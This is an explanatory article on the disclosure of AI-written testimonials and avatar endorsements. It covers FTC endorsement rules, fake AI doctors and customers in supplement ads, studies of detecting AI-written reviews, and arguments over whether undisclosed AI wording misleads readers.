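# Disclosure of AI-written testimonials, first-person endorsements and promotional self-descriptions

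## What are AI-written testimonials, and what would disclosure mean?

An AI-written testimonial is a first-person statement, written by generative AI, that promotes a product, business or person. These statements appear in customer reviews, social media advertisements and the "about me" pages of people with something to sell. Some sellers also use AI to generate the speaker, including a face, voice and life story. Lawmakers and platforms have begun to require some sellers to disclose the use of AI, but they differ on which uses must be disclosed.

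Melanskia, an Amish woman on Instagram, is an AI avatar used to sell Modern Antidote, a supplement drink mix that costs just under $50 a jar on Amazon. Her account had more than 300,000 followers by March 2026, according to *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements on social media*, a New York Times story that ran in The Star. The videos showed her milking cows, baking bread and warning against shop-bought food, and the account did not disclose that she was an avatar. Josemaria Silvestrini, who runs the company from Shanghai, markets the mix almost entirely through AI avatars. He claims that it acts on microplastics in the body, and plans a clinical study once he can afford it. David Hagenbuch, a marketing professor, reviewed the videos for CommPRO's *How AI Stealth Influencers Are Becoming Health Influencers* (2026). He found topics such as five spices "forbidden in my Amish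 community", and noticed that the videos promoted the same product for every health problem.

### Endorsements, testimonials and reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, defines an endorsement in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser need not be real, because the test depends on what the audience is likely to believe, and the definition covers a party that "could be or appear to be" an individual.

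A testimonial is a type of endorsement, an advertising message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of a customer or a well-known person. A consumer review is a customer's evaluation, real or purported, on a site or page that collects such evaluations, and it can be a star rating with no text. The definition of a consumer review comes from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2024 rule on fake reviews, which FTC staff attached to the *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025).

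The Amazon comments on the supplement Modern Antidote are consumer reviews. Some buyers wrote that it made them feel better, and one called it an "AI SCAM". The Instagram videos are advertising. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that a review becomes a testimonial when a business puts it into its own marketing, even if the wording doesn't change. A remark on a general forum such as Reddit is not a consumer review in this sense, but it might become a testimonial if an advertiser paid for it.

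Seller profiles fit these definitions poorly, even though they may be persuasive and false. An endorsement must come from someone other than the advertiser, and a person who describes herself to sell her own goods or services is the advertiser.

### Four things a recommendation can convey

A reader of the testimonial "I ran in these for a month and I love them" can infer that the speaker exists, that she had the experience she describes, that she holds the opinion, and that she chose the words. Any one of these inferences can be false while others are true.

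Whether a speaker exists matters partly because viewers judge a testimonial by who seems to be giving it. Timothy Caulfield, research director at the University of Alberta's Health Law Institute, told the Times that people buying wellness products rely on perceptions of authenticity and identity. An Amish farm woman who warns about factory food has a credibility with viewers that a chemistry graduate in Shanghai lacks, even if both recommend the same powder.

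The FTC distinguishes a reviewer's experience from her opinion. It describes experience as "what actually happened when they used or otherwise experienced" the product. A runner who wore a shoe for a month, hated it and writes that she loves it is truthful about having used it but not about her opinion. A fan of the brand who falsely claims to have worn the shoe misrepresents her experience, even if her enthusiasm is sincere. The 2024 rule covers misrepresentations of experience, but FTC staff say it does not apply to a reviewer who merely claims to like something she dislikes. The older Guides also cover dishonest opinions.

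Wording is the least strict of the four. People can endorse a product without saying anything. The FTC, for example, counts a television advertisement for golf balls as an endorsement if it shows a famous golfer hitting drives without speaking. People can also put their names to words that someone else drafted, as politicians and chief executives often do.

Generative AI has made it cheap to create the appearance of any of these facts without the others. Caulfield observed that a brand can try a huge variety of avatars at little expense until one works.

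### Seven versions of one recommendation

The differences are easier to see when the product stays the same. Suppose that the product is a running shoe.

1. Ana buys the shoe, runs in it for a month and writes her own review.
2. Ana jots down rough notes after the same month of running. An AI tool polishes them into paragraphs, and she reads the text, approves it and posts it.
3. Ana types only "five stars". The tool expands this into a full review with a wet trail, a half-marathon and a sore heel that got better, all of which it made up. The review appears under her name.
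4. The seller has AI generate a delighted customer, complete with name, photograph and review. She does not exist.
5. Real customers wrote praise for the shoe. In the seller's video a synthetic performer speaks their words.
6. A character that the seller openly presents as artificial says "I love these shoes."
7. A running coach who sells the shoe has AI write the "about me" profile on her website, in the first person.

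| Case | Does the speaker exist? | Did the speaker have the experience? | Does the speaker hold the opinion? | Who chose the words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana's own review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ana |
| 2. Polished notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI, from Ana's notes and with her approval |
| 3. Expanded "five stars" | Yes | She bought the shoe; the details are fiction | She gave five stars | AI |
| 4. Generated customer | No | No | No | AI, on the seller's instruction |
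| 5. Synthetic performer, real reviews | The customers do; the performer does not | The customers did | The customers do | The customers |
| 6. Openly artificial character | No, and the seller is open about it | No | No | The seller or its AI tool |
| 7. Coach's profile | Yes | Depends on whether the profile is accurate | Presumably; she also earns from sales | AI |

An AI-assisted testimonial comes from a real person and describes a real experience, with AI supplying some or all of the wording, as in Case 2 of the table. A fabricated testimonial has a speaker who does not exist or did not have the experience described, as in Case 4. Testimonials can also be fabricated without AI, for example when a business employs one person to write fifty reviews under fifty names.

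Case 3 doesn't fit neatly under either term. Ana is a real customer, and her star rating would count as a consumer review on its own, but the heel recovery in the testimonial didn't happen to anyone.

*Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026), written for the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, draws a distinction that Case 5 needs. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated human figure that viewers cannot recognise as any real person. A digital replica is a realistic copy of an actual person's face, voice or likeness. If the seller had generated a video of Ana herself reading her review, that would be a digital replica, and her consent would matter in a way that it cannot for a synthetic performer.

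Case 6 depends on the word "openly". Brands used virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media followings, well before the current generation of AI video. Hagenbuch recalls that when he wrote about Lil Miquela, one of the best known, in 2019, even an untrained eye could tell that such endorsers were artificial. By August 2026, he writes, virtual influencers had become much harder to detect, so a seller who wants to be open about a realistic character now has to tell the audience it is artificial.

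### Ghostwriters and actors came first

Advertisers attributed their own words to other people long before they had language models, and regulators had rules for it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already defined an endorsement by whether consumers were likely to attribute the message to someone other than the advertiser. The FTC's cases against false testimonials are older still. They include one from 1979 over testimonials about the jobs that a company's school graduates had obtained, and one from 1990 over endorsements for a weight-loss product, a baldness treatment and an impotency treatment.

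The FTC lets an advertiser present an endorser's message in words other than her own. The advertiser may not claim that the words are exactly hers, for instance by putting them in quotation marks, or reword her message in a way that distorts her opinion or experience. The provision does not distinguish between rewording by a person and rewording by an AI. Under FTC staff guidance, a business that writes a testimonial and then finds someone to give it should have a reasonable basis for thinking that the text is truthful about that person's experience.

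The FTC treats actors similarly, and its examples depend largely on what viewers are likely to think. If two unnamed shoppers in a supermarket commercial chat about how clean a detergent gets their clothes, the scene is obviously fictional, so it is not an endorsement. If a well-known actor hosts an infomercial, demonstrates a home gym and calls it the most effective he has ever tried, that is an endorsement even though he is reading from a script, because viewers are likely to believe that the view is his. If he only describes the machine's features and gives the price, it is not an endorsement. An advertiser that stages a "hidden camera" breakfast in a cafeteria with hired actors as the patrons should clearly disclose that they are actors, since viewers may well take them for actual customers.

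An old rule also covers the use of other people's faces. A website for an acne treatment can carry accurate testimonials from real users and still mislead if it sets them beside stock photographs of people with near-perfect skin. A generated face next to a true review, as in Case 5, raises the same issue. How the law now treats each of the seven cases takes longer to explain, but it builds on existing rules.

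### What a disclosure would disclose

People who call for disclosure of AI testimonials can mean different things. They may mean the older duty to disclose a material connection, which is a payment, gift, job or family tie between endorser and seller that readers would want to know about. They may also mean a newer idea, the AI-origin label, which is a notice that AI generated or altered the content.

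Disclosing a connection to a company and disclosing the use of AI are separate matters. If the shoe company sends Ana a free pair in return for a post, and she writes every word herself, she has a material connection to disclose and no AI to mention. If she pays full price and lets AI polish her notes, she has AI use to mention but no material connection. The coach in Case 7 has both a financial interest and an AI-written page, but the shop on the same website may make her interest plain, and the FTC is concerned with connections that the audience would not expect. The agency's 2024 rule requires disclosure only from company insiders and their relatives, and has no general requirement to disclose AI.

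The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know appears in their advertisements. This duty applies regardless of whether anyone was paid or whether the claims about the product are true. The definition of a synthetic performer covers only visual and audiovisual performances, so the law does not apply to AI-written text reviews. It also exempts audio advertisements.

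Instagram took a similar approach in 2026. It began to require an "AI-generated profile" label on accounts that feature AI-generated people and said it would cut the reach of accounts that leave the label off, as reported in Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. People who use generative AI as part of a creative process do not need the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. Both approaches require disclosure of an artificial speaker. Neither covers Ana's polished notes in Case 2, though a rule about wording would.

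A broad label raises a different problem. If Case 2 and Case 4 are both labeled "AI-generated", readers see the same notice on a real runner's account of a real month and on a testimonial from a customer the seller invented. They learn that software was involved, but not whether anyone wore the shoe. Protzmann adds that such a notice cannot make a false endorsement true.

Disclosure can be a visible label on a post, video or profile, or a machine-readable mark, such as a hidden watermark or file metadata, that software can detect but people do not notice. The two can work in sequence, but viewers benefit only if platforms detect AI content and label it. The Star reported that one California law requires AI companies to watermark what their systems generate, and another requires social media companies to detect and label AI content.

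Visible disclosure can be patchy, as it was in the marketing of another supplement, Rosabella's moringa capsules. The brand used many different AI avatars on TikTok, and the platform tagged some of the videos as AI-generated. Other videos that were probably AI-generated had no tag, including a series of Spanish-language posts in which naturopaths and nutritionists with different faces praised moringa in the same voice.

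## How common are they, and can readers recognise them?

No one seems to have counted AI-written testimonials specifically, but researchers and reporters have counted related material, such as advertisements with AI-made images and reviews that software classifies as AI-written. Their methods differ considerably, and two of the most useful counts come from companies that sell detection software.

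### AI in Facebook and Instagram advertisements

In September 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells detectors for synthetic media, searched Meta's public ad archive for 509 brands, including Temu, Wayfair and Lufthansa, and ran every image and video it found through its own detector. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that the detector marked 3,379 of the 37,768 files (8.9%) as fake. Only two of those 3,379 had ad copy that mentioned AI.

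The 8.9% covers much more than testimonials. A "fake" verdict applies to any AI-generated or AI-altered media, so a real shoe on a generated beach counts as fake, and so does a customer who doesn't exist. Resemble sorted 3,216 of the flagged files by content and found that 70% would pass as real photographs or footage and 46%, or roughly 1,480, showed a person. Only some of those people will have been recommending anything. Some files also came from other sources, because a search for a brand's name returns retailers, affiliates and scam pages that use the name to lure people. Resemble separated these from the 28,463 files that 389 of the brands ran on their own pages.

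The disclosure count is also limited because it covers only the words of the ad, so it would miss a notice inside the video or a label that Meta had added. Many of the flagged files would need no notice under New York's law, which applies only to synthetic performers. But even among the roughly 1,480 files that show a person, there were at most two disclosures. Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata, a machine-readable record of how a file was made, and found none. Either the tools never attached it or something stripped it out before the ads ran.

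Resemble calls every rate in its report a floor because it did not check the audio in its main collection. When it did check the audio in a smaller collection from nine betting, prediction-market and crypto brands, it identified 62 of 142 fakes from the audio alone. This is a fair point about missed fakes, but it doesn't account for real files that the detector wrongly labelled fake, which would make the rates too high. Resemble also has a commercial interest in high rates, since it advertises its detection models on the report's last page.

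### Invented doctors and customers

Reporters usually start with suspicious accounts, confirm that the people in them are invented, and then add up the audience. This shows how many people the fake accounts reach, but not what share of all accounts are fake, because nobody knows how many honest ones there are.

*AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram*, by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, tracked 25 Instagram accounts that gave health advice while posing as doctors, and reported that all 25 doctors were AI-generated. In July 2026 the accounts together had over 3.6 million followers and more than 397 million video views. One video, in which a "doctor" Huang dissolves kidney stones with coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice, had over 49 million views. Most of the accounts (64%) sold products, mainly food supplements, and three displayed Meta's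 blue verification badge. The "Dr. Marlon Campbell" account first showed a lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, and finally an African American doctor. Meta told Maldita.es that it had acted against some of the accounts.

In September 2026 the same organisation, Maldita.es, published a larger count for Facebook. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 profiles and pages in English and Spanish, with more than 81.5 million followers in total.

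In the United States, a New York Times investigation of July 2026 found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements, according to a summary quoted in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. Many of the ads seemed to target older women. Some claimed that supplements work better than prescription drugs, and one woman with an autoimmune condition bought moringa from Rosabella, whose avatars TikTok labelled only some of the time, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*. Other ads imitated ordinary customers. Kaur's *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You* quotes a fabricated testimonial in which the speaker compares day 1 and day 50 of eating beetroot. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found a similar approach on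 TikTok, where apps for tracking weight-loss drugs advertised with AI-generated images of crying women.

Silverman (2026) worked with six other newsrooms on *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, which examined more than 30,000 Meta ads for health apps, supplements and devices. They found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts, along with scores of inauthentic customer reviews and Reddit posts, and traced the network to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company with revenue of €404.3 million in 2025. Meta showed the ads in their sample over 400 million times in the European Union in a year. Fake experts can be created without AI, and the figure of 70 includes invented people regardless of the tools used to make them, so it should be counted with fabricated testimonials generally rather than with AI-made ones.

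Juul (2026), in *Ulovligt på flere niveauer* ("Illegal on several levels"), an article for the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet, describes Facebook ads for established Danish companies in which AI-generated customers recommend the company's services and tell fictional stories about their experiences. TjekDet showed three examples to Forbrugerrådet Tænk, the Danish consumer council, which judged all three misleading. The companies replied that outside agencies had made and placed the ads. Three examples can't show how common the practice is in Denmark, but they do show that it extends beyond supplement sellers and scammers to established companies.

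### AI-written reviews on Amazon and Trustpilot

The clearest estimate for text reviews on a named platform is for Amazon. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products through a detector made by Pangram, the company that published the study. The detector classed 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-generated with high confidence. Of those 909, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human-written reviews, and 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

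Spero takes the last figure as a sign that shoppers can no longer rely on the badge, but many of those reviewers may have been real customers like Ana in Case 2, who ran in the shoes and used a tool to tidy up her notes. Bazaarvoice's *Research* reports that reviewers use AI to edit rather than to ghostwrite. The company sells review software, and its research began with a survey of more than 1,300 adults. Spero allows that some customers may struggle to find the words, but says the difference doesn't matter because the review may misrepresent the product either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to know how many of the 909 had used the product they praised.

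The share of reviews written by AI is also different from the share that are fake. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a trade in five-star reviews on Amazon and Google, in which sellers offer people free products or commissions, often through Facebook. These reviews can be written without a language model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 UK government study which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. That is over three times Spero's share, although the two figures cover different sites and years. Some fakes will be in both counts, but Spero's also includes honest reviews polished with AI and leaves out fakes written by people.

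Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, avoided detectors altogether. They had 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They reasoned that if people were using AI to write fake reviews, the reviews should change whenever OpenAI released a better model or cut its prices. To separate this from everything else that happens in a given week, they compared two groups of reviews in the seven days before and the seven days after each event:

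effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

Trustpilot ties verified reviews to a confirmed transaction or experience, so they should change less than unverified reviews when a new AI model comes out. The average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect came from new models, not price cuts.

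These changes are small, and their direction is surprising. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms use AI mainly to attack their rivals. They add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, so the praise disappears before anyone can study it. Their method also assumes that verified reviews contain little AI writing, but most of the Amazon reviews that Pangram's detector flagged were verified. The two sites verify reviews differently, but if both Trustpilot groups contain AI writing, subtracting one from the other hides part of it. The length of the reviews and their similarity to each other did not change detectably, though a wave of machine text might have been expected to change them.

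Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot measure the total share of reviews written by AI. Trustpilot reports that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, but that figure includes all fakes, whether or not AI wrote them.

### How false positives distort a small share

Spero's 3% is the share that a detector flagged, and a detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI text, and it flags some human text. So:

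flagged share = (detection rate × AI share) + (false-positive rate × human share)

Spero gives no false-positive rate. The detector flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews. The table shows how many of the 30,000 would be AI-written if the detector catches 90% of AI reviews.

| False-positive rate | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews correctly flagged | AI reviews in total | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
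| 0% | 0 | 909 | 1,010 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 293 | 616 | 684 | 2.3% |
| 2% | 593 | 316 | 351 | 1.2% |
| 3% | 900 | 9 | 10 | 0.03% |

If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, nearly a third of the reviews Spero flagged would be human-written. If it wrongly flagged 3%, almost all of them would be.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on which row of the table is realistic. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, they ran an open version of Pangram's detector over 490,000 English-language web pages from 2021 to 2026. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and nearly all of those flags should be errors. Pangram's commercial model flagged very few of the early pages, according to the report's methodology. Spero counted only high-confidence verdicts, so his study probably belongs near the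 top of the table. But these error rates are for web pages. Detectors generally do better on longer text, and the 1,000 Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined averaged 30 words.

False positives matter much less when the true share is larger. In the first half of 2026 the open detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages. Assuming, as before, 90% detection and 1% false positives, the true share would be about 9.4%, because the AI pages it misses roughly balance the human pages it wrongly flags. The flagged share had been 6.64% half a year earlier, so a new count of Amazon reviews would probably be higher than Spero's, which dates from July 2025.

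### The first experiments with readers

People also struggle to recognise AI-written self-descriptions. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published the best-known test in the journal PNAS in 2023. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read first-person self-presentations of the kind found on professional, dating and holiday-rental sites, similar to the running coach's "about me" page in Case 7, and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right 50–52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

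Readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. These cues seemed sensible but carried almost no information, because a model that has learned from people's profiles also writes "I", "we're" and "my husband". The cues were also predictable, and the researchers showed that text built around them could seem more human to readers than text people had written.

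All this happened with models from before ChatGPT, which wrote far less well than today's. But the public had also seen much less AI text then, so readers might still have become better at recognising it.

### Product reviews since 2025

Readers have generally not been able to recognise AI-written reviews. Meng and colleagues tested 300 UK adults, chosen to match the national population, on 50 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real and half were written by OpenAI's o1 model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time.

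The researchers first measured what real reviews look like, then told the model to copy it, including slang, stray capitals and an average of five mistakes for every ten reviews. They also asked for touches of personal memory "to suggest genuine product use", so the model had to invent the experience that a testimonial is supposed to report. The fakes used more first-person pronouns than the real reviews (2.56 on average against 1.44), a cue that had misled readers in the PNAS study. A seller who uses a one-line prompt might well get something easier to spot. A few of the "real" reviews may also have been paid for, since they came from a general collection of Amazon reviews.

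People consistently erred by distrusting positive reviews, and they were especially likely to believe fake negative ones. If Lerman and colleagues are right that the AI reviews on Trustpilot are mostly attacks on competitors, readers are worst at recognising the most common kind of AI review there.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 detection studies from 2025 and 2026 and found much the same. In one of the two studies that used restaurant reviews, 151 consumers were right 53.2% of the time, and in the other, 80 people got about half of 800 judgments right. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. Ramos based the error margins on the number of participants, which is often small, so readers in some of these studies may still have had a modest ability to recognise AI text.

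People were better at recognising AI voices. They beat chance in all three of the review's voice studies, and in one of them Korean listeners were right 75.4% of the time. Results for images were mixed. In one study people spotted 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev, and in another they did worse than chance on AI-generated faces. The review covers only text, still images and voice, so it doesn't show whether viewers can recognise a moving, talking avatar like Melanskia.

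All of these participants also had an advantage over ordinary shoppers because they had been asked the question. In one small experiment in the review, 21 women held conversations with a partner who might be an AI. Those who knew this identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

### A blind test with LinkedIn posts

The tests above mostly compare human text with text that a model wrote from scratch. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) studied text that a person drafts and a model improves. They had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, rewrite each of six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 under four prompts. Three prompts asked only for refinement, as Ana does in Case 2. The fourth also told the model to add an idea that was not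 in the post, which is closer to Case 3.

Each of 214 participants saw four posts, one original and three altered by AI, with no labels and no mention of AI. They rated how trustworthy and transparent each post seemed on five-point scales before judging who had written it. On average, the AI-altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 higher for transparency. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the margins of error rule out an average effect of more than about 0.14 points either way.

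Posts with an invented idea scored about a quarter of a point higher on both scales than posts with the lightest edit, and Claude's version even scored higher than the human originals. Readers could not see that the extra material had no source, and they seem to have liked having more of it. This suggests that padding a thin review with made-up detail may not put readers off.

Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could not reliably detect the alteration, since they were right in 49.1% of judgments, wrong in 37.7% and undecided in the rest. This accuracy slightly understates their ability to tell the posts apart, because they labelled 43.0% of the altered posts as AI but only 22.4% of the originals (48 of 214). They also tended to assume that a human had written a post unless something struck them as odd, which lowered their accuracy because three out of every four posts were altered.

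A signal of that size is of little use to a single reader, for the same reason that detectors do poorly when AI reviews are rare. If one post in ten on a site were AI-altered, and readers judged posts as these participants did, fewer than one in five of the posts they called AI would actually be AI-altered.

Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognise. Readers detected 44.6% of them, compared with 38.7% when the model was only asked to refine the text. They detected Claude's posts more often than Gemma's, but trusted Claude's more.

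### Accusations in Amazon book reviews

Some readers look for AI writing even when no researcher has asked them to. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories and used a language model to find those that accused the book of being AI-written. The model flagged 38 (4.4%). Checks by hand and with a second model largely agreed, although two of the 38 contained no accusation. The reviews concern the authorship of books rather than testimonials, but they show what makes people suspicious when there is no label.

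Suspicion was concentrated in reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews raised it (35.1%). The rate was below 6% in the other seven categories, with gardening the highest at 5.7%.

The most common grounds were prose style, in eight reviews, and shallow content, in seven. Another seven gave no grounds. One reader pointed to "em dashes and three point sentences". These are newer versions of the cues in the PNAS study, and they fail in a similar way. Two reviewers made the accusation about books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. Some readers now seem to use "AI-generated" to mean that a book is bland.

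Other reviewers gave better evidence, which someone else could check. They wrote that the author of a herbal guide did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants, or that a figure in a colouring book had leaves growing out of its head. Dibia treats several independent reports of this kind as a much stronger sign of AI involvement than one person's complaint about style. But no one knows how many of the 78 books AI wrote, so the study cannot show how often the accusers were right.

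The accusations did not appear to hurt sales rank either. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* had a 4.1-star average even though half of its most prominent critical reviews raised the issue.

### Do experience, training or software help?

Experience with AI seems to help readers recognise its writing. Dibia cites research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that gave it away, though a 30-word shoe review contains far fewer clues. Expertise in the subject may not be enough. In studies Ramos reviewed, experienced surgeons could not reliably pick out AI-written papers in their own field, and professional running coaches often could not tell whether a model had written a half-marathon plan.

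Evidence on training is mixed. In an older study that Dibia cites, training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55%. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study of 254 Czech speakers by researchers at Charles University in Prague, reports more success. Participants saw pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and were told immediately after each guess whether they were right. They improved, and became better at judging their own ability. By contrast, shoppers see reviews one at a time, without a matching human text for comparison, and never learn whether they guessed correctly.

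General-purpose chatbots are no better than people at recognising AI-written reviews. Meng and colleagues gave their 50 reviews to several leading language models, which did as badly as the human participants or worse. The models relied on superficial features such as length and tended to classify most reviews as real. Purpose-built detectors do better, at least on averages over many texts, but they are less dependable for a single text. Pew Research Center compared Pangram's open and commercial detectors on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96% of them. However, most pages are easy cases that both detectors classify as human-written, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

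Even a perfect detector would show only who chose the words. It would flag Ana's AI-polished notes about a month of real running, but pass a five-star review that a broker's recruit typed by hand in exchange for free shoes. Meng and colleagues argue that review sites should rely on trustworthy purchase verification instead. That would exclude the invented customer in Case 4, but not Ana in Case 3, who bought the shoes but whose heel recovery is made up.

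## Does an undisclosed AI testimonial mislead its readers?

A testimonial misleads when it leaves a reader with a false belief, and this matters most when the belief would change what the reader buys. Readers rarely recognise AI wording, so they usually learn about it only if the person who posts the testimonial tells them. Not knowing doesn't by itself mean they have been misled, just as a shopper who doesn't know whether a review was typed on a phone or a laptop believes nothing false.

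Few people would defend the invented customer in Case 4. Case 2 is harder to settle, because Ana ran in the shoes and likes them but let an AI tool write up her notes.

### The ghostwriting argument

On one view, Ana's review misleads nobody. Shoppers want to know how the shoes held up over a month, and she tells them truthfully. If a sister who writes well had turned her notes into paragraphs, nobody would expect Ana to disclose it.

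People have long accepted ghostwriting. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper story about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a high-society woman with a book. Ghostwriters defend the trade as consensual and collaborative. High-end ghostwriters now charge mid-six-figure fees, so chatbots give ordinary people help that celebrities have long bought. Requiring disclosure only from chatbot users would favour people who can afford a ghostwriter.

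In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about people who use chatbots to write to their partners. They distinguish feeling something from putting it into words. Someone else can draft the message, as friends and greeting-card companies have long done, but nobody can feel on another person's behalf. One user, for example, knew they were sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive. By the same reasoning, anyone can help Ana write her paragraph, but nobody can do her month of running for her.

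Two FTC commissioners made a similar point in 2024 when they voted against the agency's case over Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate reviews. They objected that a consumer could use it to draft an honest and accurate review. Smith (2024), in *The Growing AI Conundrum*, replied for the consumer group Truth in Advertising that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr marketed its tool to companies. This is a good reply about a paid review generator, but a weaker one about general-purpose chatbots, which people already use for other things.

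Even ghostwriting doesn't excuse invented events, because the claim is false whoever writes it. Anderson recalls that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met Kim Jong Un.

Anderson thinks that readers still want the words to come from the person on the byline. Her main example is an email that Vanderbilt University sent to students in 2023 after a shooting at another university, with a line in tiny type saying that it was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were furious. But the email disclosed this, so they were not upset by a false belief about who wrote it. People can find AI wording cold or lazy without being deceived by it.

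### Wording as evidence about the author

The opposing view is that readers learn about a person from how she writes, so undisclosed AI wording gives them false beliefs about her even if every stated fact is true.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) give the most developed version in *Undermining Mental Proof*. They call an action a "mental proof" if it gives others good reason to believe something they cannot see about a person's mind, such as what she knows or cares about. A careful apology is one example, because it takes thought to work out what went wrong and why it hurt.

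Part of their explanation comes from signalling theory in economics. An action is a credible signal if it is worth the effort for honest people but not for fakers. Applied to a detailed shoe review, the condition is:

cost to a real user < benefit of being believed < cost to a faker

Suppose a real runner needs 10 minutes to write a detailed review, a faker needs 60 minutes of research, and being believed is worth 20 minutes of effort to either of them. Only the runner writes, so detail is a sign of use. If AI cuts both times to one minute, both write, and detail no longer helps readers tell them apart. If AI only halves the times, to 5 and 30 minutes, only the runner writes, so detail is still a sign of use.

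The rest of Wojtowicz and DeDeo's explanation comes from cryptography. People can prove that they know something by doing what would be very hard without that knowledge. Before chatbots, a reviewer who mentioned that a shoe's laces start to fray after 200 kilometres had probably run that far, but a chatbot can now supply the same detail. Wojtowicz and DeDeo write about apologies, cold emails and job interviews, not product reviews. But they expect mental proofs to matter most among strangers who may profit from lying and have no other way to establish trust, and these conditions largely apply to review pages.

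This is a strong argument about what AI does to reviews in general, but a weaker one against Ana. Her readers are right to believe that she has the knowledge a detailed review implies. They lose out because someone who never wore the shoes can now write a review just like hers.

An argument by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does apply to Ana. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he distinguishes producing a text from "nodding along while reading" one. An author who reads a finished draft tends to accept an approximate word, when writing the sentence herself would have made her search for the right one. Ana might have written that the shoes are fine once broken in, but if she is shown a draft that calls them "incredibly comfortable", she might think that is close enough and post it.

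In response to Schwitzgebel's writing about philosophy papers, a commenter, Dale Miller, raised an objection that also applies to reviews. Miller argued that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote the paper. A "Verified Purchase" badge might similarly replace wording as evidence, but only partly, because it shows that Ana bought the shoes, not how much she liked them.

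Neither side objects to spelling checkers. The dispute is about uses of AI that go beyond minor corrections but stop short of writing a review from scratch. Wang and Luppi treat AI as an instrument when it corrects spelling or suggests synonyms, and as a participant once it starts to work out what the writer should say. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which light use of AI, such as fixing grammar, did not make an apology seem less authentic.

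### Do readers assume that the author chose the words?

Undisclosed AI use can mislead readers about authorship only if they assume that the named person wrote the testimonial. Readers who already suspect that half of all reviews come from a chatbot would be misled less.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this with 647 US adults. Each imagined receiving an email and gave their impression of the sender. One group learned that the sender had written it and another that AI had. A third group heard that the sender might have used AI, and a fourth heard nothing about AI at all. If people allow sensibly for uncertainty, their impression should be a weighted average:

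impression = (chance a person wrote it × impression of a known human author) + (chance AI wrote it × impression of a known AI user)

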